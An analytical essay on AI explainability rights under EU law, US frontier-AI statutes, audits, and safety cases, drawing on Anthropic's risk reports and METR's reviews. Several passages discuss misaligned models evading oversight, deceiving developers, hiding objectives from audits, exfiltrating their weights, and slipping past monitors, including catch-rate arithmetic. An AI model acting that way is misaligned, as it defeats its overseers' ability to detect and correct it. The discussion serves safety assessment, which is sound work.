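### Rudin's case for models that people can read

The lender could avoid much of this trouble by not using a neural network. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She objects to the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. The simpler model must be wrong about some cases, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. If it matches the original nine times in ten, one applicant in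 ten may get an explanation of a decision that the original did not make.

Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age or income. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Using data from Florida, Rudin and her colleagues found a short set of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three.

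She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. Her milder alternative would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate the best readable one is. Either rule would rightly put the burden of proof on the lender, since the lender can run the comparison and Ana can't. But readable rules still need a justification. A 20-year-old man can read the Florida rules and still ask why his age and sex should count against him.

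The proposal applies to some uses of frontier models. A bank that asks a chatbot to rate loan applicants, for example, has chosen an opaque method for a job that a one-page scorecard might do just as well. The proposal doesn't apply to frontier models in general, because nobody has a readable model that can write software or prove theorems as well as they can.

### What European law entitles people to be told

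The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disputed whether this amounts to a right to explanation, as *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes. The EU's Court of Justice answered much of the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet indicated she might not be able to pay.

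The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this duty, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The employee who recited the network's arithmetic to Ana would therefore not have met it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If the agency considered some of the information a trade secret, it had to give that information to the authority or court handling the case, which would decide how much she could see.

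This is a demand for reasons, mainly causal ones. It doesn't require a mechanistic account, since a company can learn how different data would change a result by altering one entry and rerunning the model. But the word "actually" rules out a merely plausible explanation, so a bank could not simply forward a chatbot's own account of why it rejected someone.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation, which can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone and that rely on AI systems in most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, hiring and the assessment of benefit claims. The person affected can ask whoever used the system to explain its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This too is a demand for reasons, which an employer might meet by explaining that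 software ranked the candidates, mostly by experience, and that a manager interviewed the top ten. The employer would not have to explain how the software's weights produced the ranking.

Articles 13 and 14 mostly concern the functional envelope. Under article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must give the businesses that use it instructions stating its purpose, its tested accuracy and the circumstances in which it may become dangerous. The instructions must also help those businesses interpret the output, but they need to include information relevant to explaining it only "where applicable", so the article does not require every system to be explainable. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, notice when it malfunctions, resist automation bias, and override or stop it. A radiographer overseeing such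 a system could do all of this without knowing what any of its neurons does, provided the stated limitations are accurate.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU delayed them by amending the Act. The law firm Cooley reports that the amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

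It is less clear whether the delay covers article 86. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a later chapter, which suggests that it took effect in August 2026 as planned. However, the rule that defines a high-risk system is in one of the delayed sections, so a company could argue that article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a claim.

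### Frameworks, incident reports and auditors in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophes rather than individual decisions. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold Schmidt and his fellow advisers had proposed. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework describing how they test for dangerous abilities, what safeguards they apply and when they use outside evaluators. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

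The framework is a plan for establishing an envelope. The developer decides what the envelope should be and can also revise the plan. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic, in the latest version of its safety policy, dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Publishing the policy still lets outsiders see when a commitment has been dropped.

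Incident reports don't require an explanation of the model either, but they can show that an envelope was wrong. One reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A developer can report what the model did from its logs, but may need evidence about the model's internal workings to decide whether it was deceiving anyone or making a mistake.

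New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it also applies to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million and requires them to publish safety frameworks, but it allows only 72 hours for reporting a critical incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

The frameworks and incident reports are of little use unless someone checks them. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily agreed to hire outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that they have until the end of the month to do so, while minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled the standards. The details so far suggest that auditors will check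 internal controls, not ask for a mechanistic account or reasons for individual decisions. Such checks would provide evidence about an envelope and how well a company keeps to it.

Ajeya Cotra worked on an investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. She thinks it is too early to talk about auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that companies' claims about losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to verify or disprove. An accountant can check whether a firm has the money it claims, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other companies could then copy what works, scientists who don't profit from faster development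 could judge the evidence themselves, and everybody could see which evaluators were too friendly to companies.

Current practice is far from that, as Anthropic's experience shows. On 15 October 2026, the company announced that it had begun giving six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team has. According to the Japanese journalist Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risk. It can still redact confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors develop AI faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but readers have to take much of the reasoning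 behind them on trust.

### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Other industries require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues write that an AI developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop the model from causing one, or that the model would not try even if it could. They add that a developer might one day defer to AI advisers, but would first have to show that those advisers deserved trust.

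Companies have started to write documents of this kind. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that led towards a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 this work had grown into Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), which uses all three arguments. Part of it considers whether a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by spoiling safety research or copying its own weights to an outside computer.

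Anthropic begins that part by claiming that its models probably cannot evade oversight on purpose without leaving evidence. Much of the case for trusting the models depends on this claim. Anthropic had not observed severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour, but that is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective, a clean result from an audit that catches nine in ten such objectives lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If the model hides so well that the audit would catch only one in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 9 per cent.

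The argument from safeguards depends on how many times a model would have to misbehave to do serious damage. Suppose that monitoring has a 30 per cent chance of catching each attempt. A model that needs only one attempt has a 70 per cent chance of escaping notice, while one that needs ten has about a 3 per cent chance (0.7<sup>10</sup>) of doing so every time. This helps explain why Anthropic treats irreversible threats separately, since catching a model on its second attempt is little use if the first succeeded. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but a model that found one unmonitored route could use it all ten times.

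Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens a model's conversations for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Checking that the screening was working could have prevented this failure, even if nobody understood the model.

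### METR's review and the argument from inability

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because the safeguards were strong or training had made the models trustworthy. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

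The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. An evaluator that agrees with a company's conclusion but rejects much of its argument tells readers more than one that simply signs off, because they learn which part of the argument supports the conclusion.

That part gets weaker as models become more capable. In this example with invented numbers, the risk is the chance that a model tries to do something catastrophic, times the chance that it is able to succeed, times the chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

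| Model | Tries | Has the ability | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.05% |
| Next year's | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| The year after's | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |

The risk rises ninetyfold even though the safeguards are no weaker and the models are no more inclined to misbehave. To bring the risk back to 0.05 per cent through safeguards alone, the developer would have to cut the safeguards' failure rate from 50 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. In reality, the columns are also not independent, because a more capable model is probably better at getting past safeguards and at hiding its aims from its testers.

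METR's reviews over 2026 show the argument from inability weakening on the related question of whether models could automate research and development (R&D). The worry is that models doing AI research themselves could speed up progress beyond what people can oversee. In February, Anthropic rated this risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR (2026) agreed in its May review, but probably would not have if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence, which included a small staff survey in which Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no". METR relied instead on later signs, including its own tests, that the model could not do such research.

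In June, METR (2026) gave the more capable Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried before had failed, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish a limit. METR still thought that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

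Anthropic kept its rating for automated R&D at "low" in August, although models had by then reached the top of its best task-based tests. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Four days later, METR (2026) published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model substantially more capable than the recent Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still unlikely to automate AI research fully. Evaluators were thus still revising their view of the July models when a stronger one was already out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

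The argument that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm can be sound for as long as the inability lasts. But a developer that relies on this argument needs harder tests before the current ones become too easy, and another argument ready before the model acquires the ability. Likewise, any approval based on inability should lapse when a more capable version arrives.

### What should replace inability

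In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing of how such powerful systems work. He described a race between interpretability and the models' growing abilities, and hoped that researchers would eventually be able to examine a model much as doctors use a brain scan. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He also urged other companies to invest in the research, and argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead over China, part of which they could use to make models easier to understand.

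Twenty months later, Anthropic has better tools and uses them to examine models before release, but it cannot yet certify that a model has no hidden objective. None of the eight main claims in its August assessment of misalignment is that researchers understand how the models work, and METR's judgment rested on models' limited ability. So far, then, models are advancing faster than interpretability. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei responds by calling for slower development. This follows from his original argument, since slowing the models down is the other way to give interpretability a chance to catch up. Cotra reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they slowed some training to improve safety.

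Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks developers should not count on reverse-engineering models at all. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott argue that a decade of effort in the field has produced little of practical use. They think this is because neural networks are complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose behaviour does not reduce to a few mechanisms that a person could follow. Meteorologists, for example, forecast storms without tracking individual molecules. Hendrycks would instead look for patterns across the whole network that correspond to things like honesty, then measure or change those patterns without first working out every circuit.

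Hendrycks argues persuasively against seeking a complete account of a model, for much the same reason that Lillicrap and Kording gave, which is that a model has stored a huge amount of arbitrary detail. But a safety case doesn't need a complete account. It might need to establish only whether a model has detected that it is being tested, or what makes it falsify a score, and a description of one mechanism could do that. Hendrycks's disagreement with Amodei is also narrower than it looks, because both want to look inside the model. The J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers developed after both essays appeared, finds words that a model is disposed to output without explaining the circuits behind them, so it is closer to the kind of tool Hendrycks recommends.

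Nanda expects no single method to be enough. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that interpretability tools make errors and that researchers cannot know when they have found everything important. A capable and deceptive model could also pass behavioural tests. He would therefore combine several imperfect methods, such as probes, behavioural tests and monitoring of a model's written reasoning, in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

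Using several methods helps more when they fail for different reasons. If three methods each miss one hidden fault in five, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same fault one time in 125. If they all miss the same faults, using three is no better than using one. Two behavioural tests that a model can recognise as tests are likely to fail together, as are two monitors that read the same written reasoning. A probe that reads the model's internal activity is less likely to fail along with them, because a model may behave well during a test without changing the activity the probe detects. Developers can measure the overlap by planting faults in trial models and recording which methods catch each one, although faults that arise by accident may be harder to find. A safety case that relies on several methods should report how often they fail together as well as how well each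 does alone.
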